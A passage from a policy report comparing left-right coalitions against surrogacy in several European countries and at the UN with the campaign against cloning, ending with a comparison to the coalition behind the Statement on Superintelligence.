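| Country | Feminist opponents | Catholic and right-wing opponents | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
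| France | Sylviane Agacinski and her group CoRP; CIAMS | Catholic bishops; La Manif pour Tous | Parallel campaigns, with feminists keeping their distance |
| Spain | No Somos Vasijas; Red Estatal contra el Alquiler de Vientres | Catholic bishops; Vox | Separate campaigns and open hostility on other issues |
| Italy | Se Non Ora Quando Libere; ArciLesbica; RadFem Italia | Pro Vita & Famiglia; Movimento per la Vita; Brothers of Italy | Mostly parallel campaigns, but some feminists backed the right's law |

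Sylviane Agacinski, a philosopher married to Jospin, is the best-known French opponent. She compares surrogacy to prostitution, arguing that both put women's bodies at other people's disposal. In February 2016 her group, an abortion-rights association and a lesbian organisation held a conference at the National Assembly, where participants signed a charter for the worldwide abolition of surrogacy. Any legislator who attended would have known that these opponents supported abortion.

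The largest conservative movement against surrogacy, La Manif pour Tous, began in 2012 as a campaign against same-sex marriage. In 2021 it and feminist associations both protested against a fair in Paris that promoted surrogacy. National Catholic Register reported that most of the feminist associations refused to mix with La Manif pour Tous and stood a few metres away. The separation is not complete, since Agacinski has published in the Vatican's newspaper. It also has not protected her from accusations of homophobia, and in 2019 a university in Bordeaux cancelled her lecture after activists who made that accusation threatened to stop it.

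Spanish feminists have even less reason to cooperate with the right, because they would lose allies and gain few votes. No Somos Vasijas ("We Are Not Vessels") and the Red Estatal, a national network against "womb rental", have found allies among the Socialists, who have been in government since 2018. Vox, a radical-right party, also opposes surrogacy, but it wants to restrict abortion and repeal the law on violence against women. The main conservative party, the People's Party, has wavered over unpaid surrogacy.

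In Italy the right governs, and feminists who want stricter rules have had to decide whether to accept them from Giorgia Meloni.

### Italy's law against surrogacy abroad

Before 2024, Italian courts punished people for surrogacy only if they had carried out at least part of the offence in Italy, according to an expert's memorandum published by Camera dei Deputati (2023), the lower house of parliament. A couple who did everything abroad had committed no crime. Registering the child in Italy was not a crime either, as long as the birth certificate was valid where the child was born.

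Law No. 169 of 4 November 2024 closed this gap by adding one sentence to the 2004 ban. When someone commits the offence abroad, "the Italian citizen shall be punished according to Italian law", in the translation in Università Cattolica del Sacro Cuore's *Surrogacy as a universal crime*. As for surrogacy in Italy, the penalties are three months to two years in prison and a fine of €600,000 to €1 million. The law also covers unpaid surrogacy. It does not apply to foreigners, although its supporters speak of a "universal crime".

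Parliament extended only part of the 2004 law to acts committed abroad. The law also forbids trade in eggs, sperm and embryos, but that is still an offence only on Italian territory, according to BioNews' *Italy faces backlash over surrogacy and LGBTQ families*. An Italian couple can still pay for treatment with a donor's eggs at a Spanish clinic. Like the American campaigners of Hands Off Our Ovaries, the Italian right did not target ordinary fertility patients.

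Carolina Varchi, of Meloni's party Brothers of Italy, sponsored the bill. The Chamber of Deputies approved it on 26 July 2023, and the Senate passed it on 16 October 2024 by 84 votes to 58, according to ANSA's *Senate gives final OK to bill against surrogacy* (2024). Meloni called it "a common-sense rule against the commodification of the female body and children", a description that a feminist abolitionist could also have used.

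The anti-abortion organisations had their own reasons for supporting the law. ANSA's *Pro-life group hails surrogacy universal crime law* (2024) reported that Pro Vita & Famiglia treated it as the reward for years of campaigning and immediately called for an international ban. Movimento per la Vita (2024) declared that people do not buy children, sell them or give them away, which rules out unpaid surrogacy as well as paid. The Catholic Daily Compass supported the bill but considered it fundamentally flawed because it saw IVF as the underlying wrong. Feminists who wanted the same law could see from this that some of its other supporters hoped to act against IVF next.

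#### The feminists who wanted a tougher law

Se Non Ora Quando Libere comes from the left and grew out of a women's movement that led mass demonstrations against Silvio Berlusconi in 2011. In *Riconoscere i vissuti contro l'ideologia della vera madre*, Zuffa (2023) writes that the group published an appeal in 2015 rejecting the idea that surrogacy is "an act of freedom or love" and calling for a ban beyond Italy's borders. Parliament was then debating civil unions and whether a gay person could adopt a partner's child. Zuffa notes that another feminist appeal came out in 2023, just as a committee of the Chamber began work on the right's bills. The bishops' newspaper, Avvenire, observed that the text appealed mainly to the centre-left.

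Izzo, one of the founders of Se Non Ora Quando Libere, testified to that committee in April 2023. She asked Italy to keep surrogacy a crime and to seek a United Nations recommendation against it, like the one against female genital mutilation. She did not ask deputies to prosecute Italians who go abroad for surrogacy. She also responded to the concern that a ban endangers abortion rights. Women won the right to abortion, she said, by insisting that all of procreation belongs to the woman who goes through it. She argued that surrogacy weakens the basis of that right by dividing procreation into an egg, a pregnancy and a baby, each of which can be sold. On this argument, a feminist can oppose surrogacy because she supports abortion rights. It will not convince someone who thinks a woman's authority over her pregnancy includes the right to carry a child for others.

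Other feminists endorsed the tougher law outright. Brussels Signal's *Italy approves bill criminalising surrogate motherhood* (2024) cited RadFem Italia and the Network for the Inviolability of the Female Body among the law's supporters. Eugenia Roccella, the minister responsible for family policy, led a women's liberation group in the 1970s and later became a spokeswoman for Catholic family campaigns. But few feminists on the left still regard her as one of their own, so she could not connect the two sides as Jeremy Rifkin had in the American campaigns.

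#### The feminists who rejected it

In *Una donna non è un corpo muto* (2023), Nicchi wanted the law to stop speculation in women's bodies and protect women who might lose their children. But she objected to a total ban because it punishes very different situations in the same way and does nothing to protect women from a clandestine market. Carloni called the law an ideological manifesto and thought it unconstitutional.

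Paolozzi (2024), in *Gpa, le tante voci del femminismo*, described herself as undecided about surrogacy. She complained that a "compact and militarised" line-up of feminists supported the new criminal offence while its feminist critics were in disarray. To her, the law seemed aimed at two men stopped at an airport gate with a newborn. She thought the objections of anti-surrogacy feminists deserved a hearing, but that the homophobic right had absorbed them. She wanted regulation that did not erase the birth mother, and she wanted gay couples to be able to adopt.

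Italy's law against pursuing surrogacy abroad applies to everyone, and most Italians who use surrogacy are heterosexual, but the law is likely to fall hardest on gay men. Two men who return with a baby and a foreign birth certificate attract attention that a man and a woman can avoid. International IDEA's *Senate passes bill criminalising pursuing surrogacy abroad* (2024) notes that critics also point out that gay couples in Italy are already excluded from adoption and IVF.

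The right had enough votes to pass the Italian bill without feminist help. The feminists supplied an argument that did not depend on religion or the traditional family, but they received no concession in return, such as the adoption rights Paolozzi wanted. Their position resembled that of the progressives who backed the Weldon bill against cloning, except that the Italian bill became law.

### Slovakia and the cost of bundling

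On 26 September 2025, Slovakia's parliament added a ban on surrogacy to the constitution as part of a much larger amendment. The amendment also recognised only two sexes, male and female, limited adoption almost entirely to married couples, required parental consent for sex education, and gave Slovak law precedence over European Union law on matters of "national identity". It also guaranteed equal pay for men and women.

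Robert Fico's government needed 90 of the 150 votes and got exactly 90. Fico leads Smer, a party that calls itself social democratic, but he relied on votes from opposition conservatives, mainly the Christian Democrats. Europe's Socialist parties expelled Smer the following month. Slovak family law had made surrogacy contracts void since 2005, and hardly anyone was campaigning to legalise them. The ban therefore changed little in practice, but it fit a package meant to show that Slovakia would resist liberal ideas about the family.

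Bundling appeals to anyone who wants a ban to last, because a future government would again need 90 votes to remove it. Removing Michigan's ban took only a simple majority in each chamber and the governor's signature.

Combining the surrogacy ban with clauses on sex and adoption sacrifices the partnership with feminists. A Slovak feminist who opposed surrogacy but supported transgender rights or adoption by gay couples could not endorse one clause without helping the others. The package also ties the ban's reputation to unrelated disputes. If a later majority sets out to undo the clauses on sex and adoption, defenders of the surrogacy ban will have to persuade it to spare theirs, and they will have few allies in it. Governor Andrew Cuomo had used the same tactic to repeal New York's ban, by putting the repeal into a budget bill.

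Left-wing politicians also tie surrogacy bans to other causes. The Spanish law of 2023 that calls surrogacy violence against women was mainly an abortion law, which let girls of 16 and 17 have an abortion without their parents' consent. Conservatives who opposed surrogacy voted against it. In 2019 two Democratic Party politicians in the Italian region of Emilia-Romagna attached an anti-surrogacy amendment to a bill against homophobia. ArciLesbica's national leadership praised the amendment, while the region's feminist associations and other gay-rights groups condemned it, according to Gaynews (2019). ArciLesbica had lost several local branches the year before, including the one in Bologna. In both cases, the link made the ban safer to support among the politicians' allies but gave the other camp a reason to vote against it.

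### Three networks with one goal

Three international networks campaign to abolish surrogacy, and each has a different answer to the question of who may belong.

| Network | Members | Main demand |
|---|---|---|
| Stop Surrogacy Now (2015) | At its launch, 16 organisations and more than 100 individuals from 18 countries, with opposing views on abortion | An end to surrogacy in every country and a United Nations declaration against it |
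| International Coalition for the Abolition of Surrogate Motherhood (2018) | Feminist associations and individual women from Europe, the Americas and Asia | Abolition as a matter of women's and children's rights |
| Casablanca Declaration (2023) | At its launch, about 100 lawyers, doctors, psychologists and others from 75 countries | A treaty to abolish surrogacy, and national laws that also punish citizens who go abroad |

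Stop Surrogacy Now asked its members to set aside their disagreements. *Surrogacy*, from the Charlotte Lozier Institute, an American anti-abortion research group, described the mix of views as one of the campaign's notable features. Kathleen Sloan promised in Public Discourse that the campaign's members would not let the surrogacy industry "divide and therefore conquer us".

Izzo joined that campaign and then helped build a network on different terms, the feminist coalition known as ICASM in English and CIAMS in French. She told Italian deputies that its member associations were "all pro-choice". ICASM's *Surrogacy and Human Rights* (2025) states that the members share a radical feminist analysis of surrogacy, which excludes most conservatives without naming them. Members can also point to this shared position when opponents accuse them of a hidden campaign against abortion, whereas Sloan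 and Jennifer Lahl could answer that accusation only in person.

The Casablanca Declaration began on 3 March 2023 at a meeting of its signatories in Morocco. According to Nijenhuis's *Experts worldwide sound the alarm on surrogacy* (2023), they came from several backgrounds and had different motives. The committed Christians who started it chose to address governments as lawyers and doctors. One participant was FAFCE (2024), a federation of Catholic family associations. The signatories want to ban both paid and unpaid surrogacy. They also asked states to punish nationals who use surrogacy abroad, and Italy did so more than a year later. Their coordinator, Bernard Garcia Larrain, later called Italy "an example to follow" in Catholic World Report's *Experts laud Italian ban on surrogacy abroad as step toward universal abolition* (2024).

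The networks borrow from one another more readily than they appear together. ICASM and the Casablanca group both sent submissions to an Australian inquiry into surrogacy law in 2025. Both argued in the same three steps that surrogacy meets the international definition of human trafficking: agencies recruit the woman, they deceive her by telling her that nobody is selling the child, that she is not its mother and that it is not hers, and they do this to exploit her. The match is too close to be a coincidence, yet neither submission names the other group at that point. The Casablanca Declaration's *Submission to the Australian Law Reform Commission* (2025) does credit Lahl's Center for Bioethics and Culture for its collection of testimony from former surrogates.

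The argument has a weakness, because the supposed deception consists of statements about who is a mother and what counts as a sale, which are the points in dispute. A woman who knows the terms and rejects the campaigners' definitions has not been deceived in the ordinary sense. ICASM replies that nobody can consent to her own exploitation.

Members speak cautiously about the other networks. Ana Deram of CIAMS told National Catholic Register that the suspicion feminists face for working with Christians is usually unfounded. Olivia Maurel of the Casablanca group said that Catholics had welcomed her "with open arms". The Swedish feminist Kajsa Ekis Ekman goes further and favours ad hoc alliances among feminist, religious, conservative and Marxist groups. She has spoken at many Christian conferences and praises nuns in Spain for rescuing trafficked women.

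The networks often pursue the same target separately. In spring 2024 officials were about to meet in The Hague to discuss a possible treaty on recognising the parents of surrogate-born children across borders. CIAMS and 14 feminist associations helped to run a seminar in Brussels on 28 March, and the Casablanca group held its own conference in Rome in early April, as the European Institute of Bioethics reported. Both groups could object to the treaty without sharing a platform. Working separately is somewhat less efficient, but it spares the feminists the accusations that drove Michael Walzer and Herbert Gans out of the American campaign against cloning.

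### Britain's debate of September 2026

British opponents of surrogacy have a narrower ban to defend than their Italian or French counterparts. Parliament banned commercial surrogacy in 1985, after Kim Cotton bore a child for money through an American agency. Unpaid surrogacy stayed legal, but the couple need a parental order, by which a court transfers parenthood to them from the surrogate. The order requires her consent after the birth and can take months.

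Adam Frisby and Jamie Corbett, whose daughter was born to a surrogate in Connecticut, wanted the law to recognise intended parents from birth. About 113,000 people signed Frisby's petition, and MPs debated it on 7 September 2026. Today's Family Lawyer's *Government rules out bringing forward surrogacy reforms after petition triggers debate* reports that MPs from both main parties opposed the change. Tracy Gilbert, a Labour MP, asked whether a surrogate much poorer than the couple ever makes a free choice. Jonathan Hinder, also Labour, called the petition's wording "the commodification of women's bodies". The Conservatives Rebecca Smith and Neil Shastri-Hurst argued that the court process protects the surrogate and the child. Other Labour MPs spoke for reform, so Labour was as divided as Italy's Democrats.

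Some of the evidence was poor. Hinder said that many surrogates come to deeply regret surrogacy, but could not produce data when another MP asked for it. The small British study by Vasanti Jadva and colleagues suggests otherwise.

Outside Parliament, secular feminists and Christians opposed the reform in similar words. Stop Surrogacy Now UK, a women's group, made no religious argument. Its *What the Surrogacy Petition Debate really told us* (2026) defended the court process as the point at which the state can check what happened and the woman can still refuse. It objected strongly to the Labour MP Rachel Taylor's remark that it was dangerous to let someone withdraw consent that officials had properly checked. *MPs*, by the Christian Institute, an evangelical lobby group that also campaigns on abortion and marriage, reported the debate under a headline about rejecting the "commodification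 of mothers and babies". The Christian Medical Fellowship appealed to children's rights, according to Evangelicals Now's *Surrogacy reform calls are rebuffed amid ethical concerns* (2026).

There was no joint platform. Stop Surrogacy Now UK, the women's group, says in *About us* that it works alongside other campaigns in Britain and overseas, but does not name them. Campaigning separately is easier when defending an existing rule than when winning a new one, because the two sides do not have to agree on a text. Feminists who accept unpaid surrogacy and Christians who reject it can both ask Parliament to leave the law as it is.

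Their success may be temporary. The health minister, Diana Johnson, blamed the refusal on a lack of parliamentary time and said she heard the calls for change "loud and clear". In June, when asked about a women's group's report calling for a universal ban, the government had repeated that it supports surrogacy (Parallel Parliament, *Human Rights*, 2026). It also has a compromise ready. In 2023 the official law reform commissions proposed recognising the intended parents from birth if everyone had been screened and advised before conception, while giving the surrogate six weeks after the birth to go to court. That would partly answer the feminists' objection about consent but not the Christians' objection to surrogacy itself, much as New York's bill of rights for surrogates did in 2020.

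## Asking the United Nations for a worldwide ban: cloning in 2005 and surrogacy in 2026

People can go abroad for what a national ban forbids, so opponents of cloning and of surrogacy have both asked the United Nations for a worldwide ban. The General Assembly, where each state has one vote, can only pass advisory resolutions on such matters, and a treaty binds only the governments that ratify it. A campaign therefore needs the support of the countries where the clinics and laboratories are, as well as a majority.

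### How a cloning treaty became a declaration

In August 2001 France and Germany asked the General Assembly to begin work on a treaty against reproductive cloning. Hardly any government defended cloning a baby. The two governments left research cloning out of their proposal, although Germany already banned it, because they knew that states disagreed about it and they wanted to settle the easier question quickly. In December the Assembly set up a committee to consider the treaty, without a vote.

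The agreement broke down in 2002, when the United States, Spain and the Holy See, which takes part in UN debates but has no vote, insisted that a treaty cover all cloning. Costa Rica took the lead in 2003 with a complete draft, and about sixty states eventually sponsored its proposal. About twenty states, led by Belgium, backed a rival text that would have required every country to ban reproductive cloning but let each one choose whether to ban, suspend or regulate research cloning. The same dispute over research cloning had deadlocked the US Congress.

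In November 2003 Iran, acting for the Islamic states, proposed postponing the subject for two years, and won by a single vote in the Assembly's legal committee. Costa Rica and its supporters objected, and the full Assembly shortened the delay to one year. By November 2004 neither side had the broad support needed for a treaty, so they gave up on a treaty and agreed to negotiate a non-binding declaration from an Italian draft.

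| Date | Where | Question | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 November 2003 | Legal committee | Postpone for two years | 80 | 79 | 15 |
| 18 February 2005 | Legal committee | Approve the declaration | 71 | 35 | 43 |
| 8 March 2005 | General Assembly | Adopt the declaration | 84 | 34 | 37 |

The 84 states that voted for the declaration were fewer than half of the UN's 191 members at the time. Germany and France had proposed the treaty, but Germany voted for the declaration and France voted against it.

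The declaration calls on states to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life". "Inasmuch as" can mean "because", which would condemn all cloning, or "to the extent that", which would let each government decide which forms are incompatible. The declaration also doesn't define "human life". Costa Rica's side read it as condemning all cloning. Britain, which had licensed its first research-cloning project the year before, voted no because others might read it that way too, and let its scientists continue.

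### What the wider demand cost

More than twenty years later, no worldwide treaty bans cloning a baby. The narrower treaty might have failed anyway, since negotiators had not agreed on definitions or penalties, but its chances in 2001 were good. In 1997 the member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, had declared reproductive cloning contrary to human dignity.

The Council of Europe had even produced a binding ban, a 1998 protocol that prohibits creating a human being genetically identical to another but leaves each country to define "human being". The Netherlands declared that it understood the term to mean someone who had been born. Countries with opposite views of the embryo could therefore sign the same treaty. The UN's negotiators also ended up with ambiguous wording, but their text was not binding.

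Supporters of the total ban did not regret their choice. They objected to a treaty that banned only cloned births, for the same reasons as Weldon's side in Congress. They could now say that a majority of the voting states opposed all cloning. Their opponents had been just as stubborn, since Britain had said it would not sign a treaty that banned research cloning.

This position is consistent for someone who believes a cloned embryo is a person. It worked out badly for progressives such as the Center for Genetics and Society, which would have settled for a pause in research. The declaration did address one of the left's concerns by calling on states to prevent the exploitation of women in the life sciences, but that clause has no more legal force than the rest.

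Defenders can add that no cloned baby has been born, though the main reason may be that the technique worked badly in primates. In early 2018, Chinese scientists announced that they had cloned two monkeys by the method that produced Dolly. In 2015, UNESCO's bioethics committee was still asking governments for a binding treaty against reproductive cloning.

### Reem Alsalem's case against surrogacy

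In July 2025, Reem Alsalem, the UN's special rapporteur on violence against women and girls, asked states to work towards a binding treaty that prohibits surrogacy in all its forms. *The different manifestations of violence against women and girls* (Alsalem, 2025), which contains the request, is the most useful document the campaign for a worldwide ban has gained. Alsalem is an unpaid independent expert appointed by the Human Rights Council, and her recommendations do not commit the UN or any government.

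Alsalem drew on about 120 written submissions and on online consultations with 78 people. She calls all 78 people experts, but they included would-be parents and surrogates as well as doctors and agencies. Evidence gathered this way can show that an abuse happens but not how often, because organised campaigners are more likely to answer a call for submissions than surrogates with no complaints. She also relied on published research, and noted that reputable sources were few.

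Alsalem starts with the harm to surrogates, which she sorts into economic, psychological, physical and reproductive violence. Agencies reportedly refused to pay women who miscarried. Contracts required women to give up control of medical decisions in advance, and some intended parents used money or legal threats to press surrogates to have an abortion. In Argentina, prosecutors compared the treatment of poor women recruited through social media to servitude.

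A UN protocol defines the sale of a child as any transaction in which somebody hands over a child for payment or "any other consideration", and Alsalem concludes that paid surrogacy always meets this definition. She includes unpaid surrogacy in her proposed ban because generous "expenses" often disguise a fee, and because all surrogacy involves a planned separation of mother and child. She also argues that regulation fails because clients look for the country with the fewest rules.

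Alsalem reaches the same conclusion whether or not the surrogate consents. She told reporters in the United Nations' *UN / SURROGACY GENDER VIOLENCE* that people use consent as a weapon to justify the industry. Her report compares surrogacy to slavery and trafficking, which remain crimes even if the victim agrees.

Alsalem would treat surrogacy as Sweden has treated prostitution since 1999, under what campaigners call the Nordic model. The state would ban advertising and punish buyers, clinics and agencies, but not the surrogate, whom it would help to leave the trade. The birth mother would be the legal mother, and could transfer the child only after the birth, through a court adoption with the usual checks on the new parents. The genetic father's partner could adopt if that was best for the child.

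This combination suits a left-right coalition. Feminists would find it hard to support a law that sent a poor woman to prison for being exploited, and New York's 1992 ban had threatened surrogates with fines. Conservatives would get an end to unpaid as well as paid surrogacy. Alsalem does not ask for a ban on IVF or donated eggs, although the Catholic Church rejects egg and sperm donation altogether. She proposes registers of egg and sperm donors so that children can learn their origins.

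### Objections from researchers and human rights groups

Some of the strongest objections come from scholars whose work Alsalem cites. Global Issues interviewed three of them for *New Report Investigates Violence Against Women and Girls Through Surrogacy* (2025), and all three preferred reform to a ban.

Polina Vlasenko, who has studied the trade in Ukraine and Georgia, said that surrogacy is one of the few jobs a woman can combine with looking after her own child full time. Vlasenko argued that a ban would take away this income without reducing the inequality behind it, which is Radin's double bind. Sharvari Karandikar, a professor of social work at Ohio State University, said that blanket bans do not work in countries like India, where the authorities struggle to apply any policy uniformly. Karandikar would prefer supervision of doctors, better information and long-term health cover for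 surrogates. Jutharat Attawet, who researches surrogacy in Australia, blamed some of the demand for foreign surrogates on poor support at home, including doctors who know too little about surrogacy.

Alsalem had answers to some of this. Cross-border clients do avoid strict countries, and she cited reports that traffickers brought foreign women to Greece to be surrogates even though Greece regulates the practice. But one country's failure does not show that regulation never reduces abuse. Amnesty International and La Strada International, a European network against trafficking, had both told her that rules and oversight could help. Alsalem replied that existing evidence did not support this view, but the only source she gave was a submission from Voices of Israeli Sex Trade Survivors, a campaign group.

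Her use of psychological research is also uneven. Alsalem discounts the reassuring results from Susan Golombok's team because their sample was small and shrank over time. Yet she cites a 2013 paper by the same team about the same families to support the claim that surrogacy puts children at greater psychological risk. She mentions "methodological concerns" about the British study of surrogates ten years on, but raises none about a study of 50 women in India that found more depression.

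The evidence of physical harm is better, though Alsalem overstates what one study shows. She describes the dangers of Lupron, a drug that surrogates take before an embryo transfer, and then cites the Ontario study by Maria Velez and colleagues. She attributes the higher rate of complications to the use of Lupron, but the study did not test the drug.

Lawyers can dispute the two main legal steps. In 2018 another UN expert, Maud de Boer-Buquicchio, agreed that paid surrogacy as usually practised amounts to selling a child, but she thought a country could avoid this by ensuring that the surrogate is paid only for the pregnancy and is free to keep the baby. The comparison with trafficking is also disputable, because under the UN's trafficking protocol an adult's consent is irrelevant only if the trafficker used force or deception, or abused her vulnerability. Alsalem therefore has to prove one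 of these to set a surrogate's consent aside, and many American surrogates would deny all of them.

When Alsalem presented the report to the General Assembly in October 2025, Italy praised it. Australia replied that strictly regulated surrogacy offers a "safe and compassionate pathway to parenthood", and the European Union condemned exploitation but acknowledged a "diversity of views", according to C-Fam's *Human rights expert wants surrogacy ended*. In May 2026 international and regional societies of fertility specialists offered an alternative to a ban by announcing that they were drafting minimum standards for surrogacy, according to AAP's *Move towards global consensus guidelines on surrogacy*. The societies' members earn money from surrogacy, but they also know how clinics work, and a government unwilling to ban surrogacy could adopt their standards.

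### The Geneva declaration

Italy and the Holy See had been gathering support at UN meetings. In March 2026 they held an event in New York with Türkiye and Paraguay. Türkiye's representative called surrogacy a form of violence against women, although her government had withdrawn in 2021 from the main European treaty on that subject. Paraguay helped host the event but did not endorse a ban. According to the UN transcript, its minister for women said that the country had no law or official records on surrogacy and so could not yet take a definite position.

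On 22 June 2026 Italy, Chile, Cameroon and the Holy See hosted the launch of a joint political declaration in Geneva, alongside a session of the Human Rights Council. The Council did not debate or adopt the text. Eugenia Roccella, the Italian family minister, said in *Intervento della Ministra per la Famiglia, la Natalità e le Pari Opportunità* (2026) that the signatories would support an international moratorium on surrogacy and begin developing a legal framework to abolish it worldwide.

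The number of governments behind these commitments is unclear. ADF International's *Landmark Declaration Calls for International Moratorium on Surrogacy* (2026) credits "a group of states" led by Italy and Chile, but lists no signatories beyond the hosts. Argentina sent a video message. Chile was calling for a worldwide ban but had not yet passed its own. A bill that a congressional committee advanced in January was still pending in June.

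#### What the moratorium is for

Alsalem said that a temporary moratorium would let governments gather data, improve accountability and assess the consequences for human rights, according to *At U.N. event, international coalition calls for global moratorium on surrogacy* (Gonsalves, 2026). An undecided government could accept a pause on those terms. But the declaration commits its signatories to abolition regardless of what the data show.

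Giorgio Mazzoli, who directs UN advocacy for ADF International and moderated the launch, wrote in The Catholic Herald's *The tide on surrogacy is turning* that a moratorium would suspend the abuses while states worked towards a treaty banning surrogacy. Unlike the progressives who wanted to pause research cloning, these campaigners have already decided on a permanent ban. By saying so openly, they have avoided the charge of hiding their aim, but they have also given undecided states less reason to join them.

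#### All surrogacy, or only part of it

The campaign wants to ban unpaid as well as paid surrogacy, so it could lose the same kind of support that Costa Rica's proposal lost. Australia and India permit only unpaid surrogacy, and Russia has banned surrogacy for foreign clients. Governments like these might consider a treaty against paid or cross-border surrogacy, but they would have to change their own laws to ratify a total ban. The United States, which has the largest open market for wealthy foreign clients, would be unlikely to ratify either treaty.

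In October 2025 Roccella suggested updating existing treaties on women's and children's rights to cover surrogacy, according to ADF International's *UN Expert Calls for Global Ban on Surrogacy in Landmark Report* (2025). In January she said the first achievable step was a moratorium "in particular" on cross-border surrogacy, Daily Compass reported. By June the announced aim had widened to a new instrument against all surrogacy.

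European Union governments have already agreed on a measure narrower than a ban on surrogacy. Their revised trafficking directive, adopted in 2024, recognises the exploitation of surrogacy as a form of trafficking. It is aimed at people who force or deceive women into being surrogates, so Greece could accept it without closing its clinics. An abolitionist may reasonably object that such a law makes the rest of the trade look respectable. Opponents of research cloning made the same objection to a treaty against cloning babies, and they got neither that treaty nor the broader one they wanted.

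#### After the launch

The steps that followed were requests from campaigners, none of which created a moratorium. Catholic World Report's *Anti-surrogacy advocates urge UN scrutiny of Greece and Ireland* (2026) reports that a French children's rights group had filed observations for the Human Rights Council's reviews of the two countries in November. A review can produce recommendations, which the government may reject. In September, Berdejo's *ONU é instada a reconhecer barriga de aluguel* (2026) reported that a group of experts and a French organisation had asked the UN to officially recognise surrogacy as slavery.

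Opponents of surrogacy had more success in stopping a treaty they disliked. The Hague Conference, an intergovernmental body that drafts conventions on private law, had worked for over ten years on the parentage treaty that CIAMS and the Casablanca group both campaigned against. It abandoned the project in March 2026, according to Alliance VITA's *The Hague Conference has ended the international convention on surrogate motherhood* (2026). Alliance VITA opposes surrogacy and had reason to welcome the decision, but governments that allow surrogacy and those that forbid it had never been likely to agree on a text. That disagreement helped to end the convention, and it will also obstruct a treaty to abolish surrogacy.

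### Who carries the cause?

At the UN, the Catholic side of the coalition makes arguments that feminists can share. The Vatican's representative raised the coercion objection in March 2026 when he said that many surrogates cite economic need as their main reason (Holy See Mission to the UN, 2026) and asked whether the industry could survive the end of poverty. Paraguay's minister was less careful about this at the same event and began with her country's constitutional protection of life from conception. In 2024 the Holy See had claimed that opposition to surrogacy was growing among people with what Vatican News (2024) called "different political, ethical and religious positions".

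The organising work is less evenly shared. ADF International is the global arm of the Alliance Defending Freedom, the American group whose lawyers represented the surrogate McKenna West in Texas. It took part in Italy's event in October 2025, moderated the Geneva launch and promoted a joint letter calling for international action against surrogacy. More than 180 organisations had signed the letter by October 2025, and more than 220 from 40 countries had signed by June 2026. Christian Daily International's *States launch UN declaration calling for global moratorium on surrogacy* (2026) says that ADF International organised the letter, but ADF International says only that it was "among the driving forces".

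ADF International calls the signatories diverse but does not say in its announcements how many are feminist. One known signatory is C-Fam, a conservative group that lobbies at the UN on abortion and the family. The 220 signatures could come from a broad alliance, or mostly from religious and family associations with a few feminists among them. A diplomat should find out which before relying on the number.

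The footnotes to Alsalem's report are better evidence that both camps took part. They cite submissions from at least nine feminist or women's groups, including Nordic Model Now, the Swedish Women's Lobby and CIAMS. They also cite ADF International, the Heritage Foundation and Jennifer Lahl's Center for Bioethics and Culture. Alsalem cites feminist groups for much of what she writes about stereotypes and inequality. For the argument that paid surrogacy is the sale of a child, she cites Allen's law review article, ADF International and the Heritage Foundation one after another. Groups can send evidence to the same official without contacting each other, so this is the looser kind of cooperation that Whittier described.

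Alsalem connects them, somewhat as Jeremy Rifkin did in the American campaigns. Before turning to surrogacy, she had condemned prostitution and pornography as violence against women and insisted that biological sex matters in law. Feminists who want to punish men for buying sex were therefore already on her side. The Coalition Against Trafficking in Women applauded the surrogacy report the day before she presented it (CATW 2025). *Utero in affitto*, by the Italian anti-abortion group Pro Vita & Famiglia, also calls her a "precious ally" at the UN.

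The same views alienate other potential allies. Amnesty International has supported decriminalising sex work since 2016, so it was unlikely to accept a surrogacy policy modelled on laws that punish sex workers' clients. Feminists who support legal recognition for transgender people also have reason to distrust her. C-Fam observes that many groups on the other side of these disputes have not formally endorsed surrogacy. Some might be open to restricting it, but they would have to work with an official whose views they oppose on issues that matter more to them.

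Abortion is a less obvious difficulty for the coalition. Feminists can easily support Alsalem's condemnation of parents who force a surrogate to end a pregnancy. But she also writes that girls can be "victims of sex-selective abortion", and she told the General Assembly that children born through surrogacy should count themselves lucky because many such pregnancies end in forced terminations. Anti-abortion groups can quote both remarks with approval, while feminists who joined to protect surrogates might find them harder to defend.

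The dispute over sex and gender reached the Human Rights Council on the day of the Geneva launch. Alsalem presented a new report on violence against mothers and asked states to keep the word "mother" tied to female reproduction. Deseret News (2026) reported that Canada and Mexico questioned her definition and that Ireland, speaking for 26 EU member states, warned against reinforcing gender stereotypes. The EU has 27 members, so those 26 must have included nearly all of its countries that ban surrogacy. Governments that might have backed her on surrogacy were therefore arguing with her about gender.

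## Judging the left-right coalition against superintelligence by these cases

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, asked AI laboratories to pause their largest experiments for six months. Its open letter cited human cloning as a technology that society had already paused. That precedent is weaker than the letter suggested, since neither Congress nor the United Nations has passed a binding ban on cloning. Leaders of the AI coalition do not compare themselves with the opponents of cloning or surrogacy in their main documents, so the parallels between the coalitions are this report's own.

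### What the coalition asks for

The same institute released the Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* soon reported more than 50,000 signatures.

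The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), named two well-known signatories from the right: Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck. Signatories from the left included Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland. Others who signed were the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio; Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff; the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim; and Paolo Benanti, who advises the pope on AI.

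In March 2026 the institute organised a longer declaration, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). Its website lists 908 people and 313 organisations as signatories, including Bannon, Rice and Bengio. According to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026), it has 33 principles, on subjects such as child protection, monopolies and companies' liability for harm. Only one calls for prohibiting superintelligence, and it repeats the Statement's two conditions almost word for word. An organisation that cares mainly about chatbots can therefore sign without making superintelligence a priority.

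Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft signed too, although he had announced in November 2025 that he was forming a team to build what he calls "humanist superintelligence". He can support a prohibition that ends when scientists agree that superintelligence is safe and still expect to build it one day.

The AFL-CIO, the main American trade union federation, kept some distance by having its Tech Institute support the spirit of the declaration in a separate statement. The institute added that work is essential to human dignity and that nobody should concede that AI adoption is inevitable. The unions could then join the campaign without giving up their own demands, much as feminists had when they opposed the egg trade under their own name.

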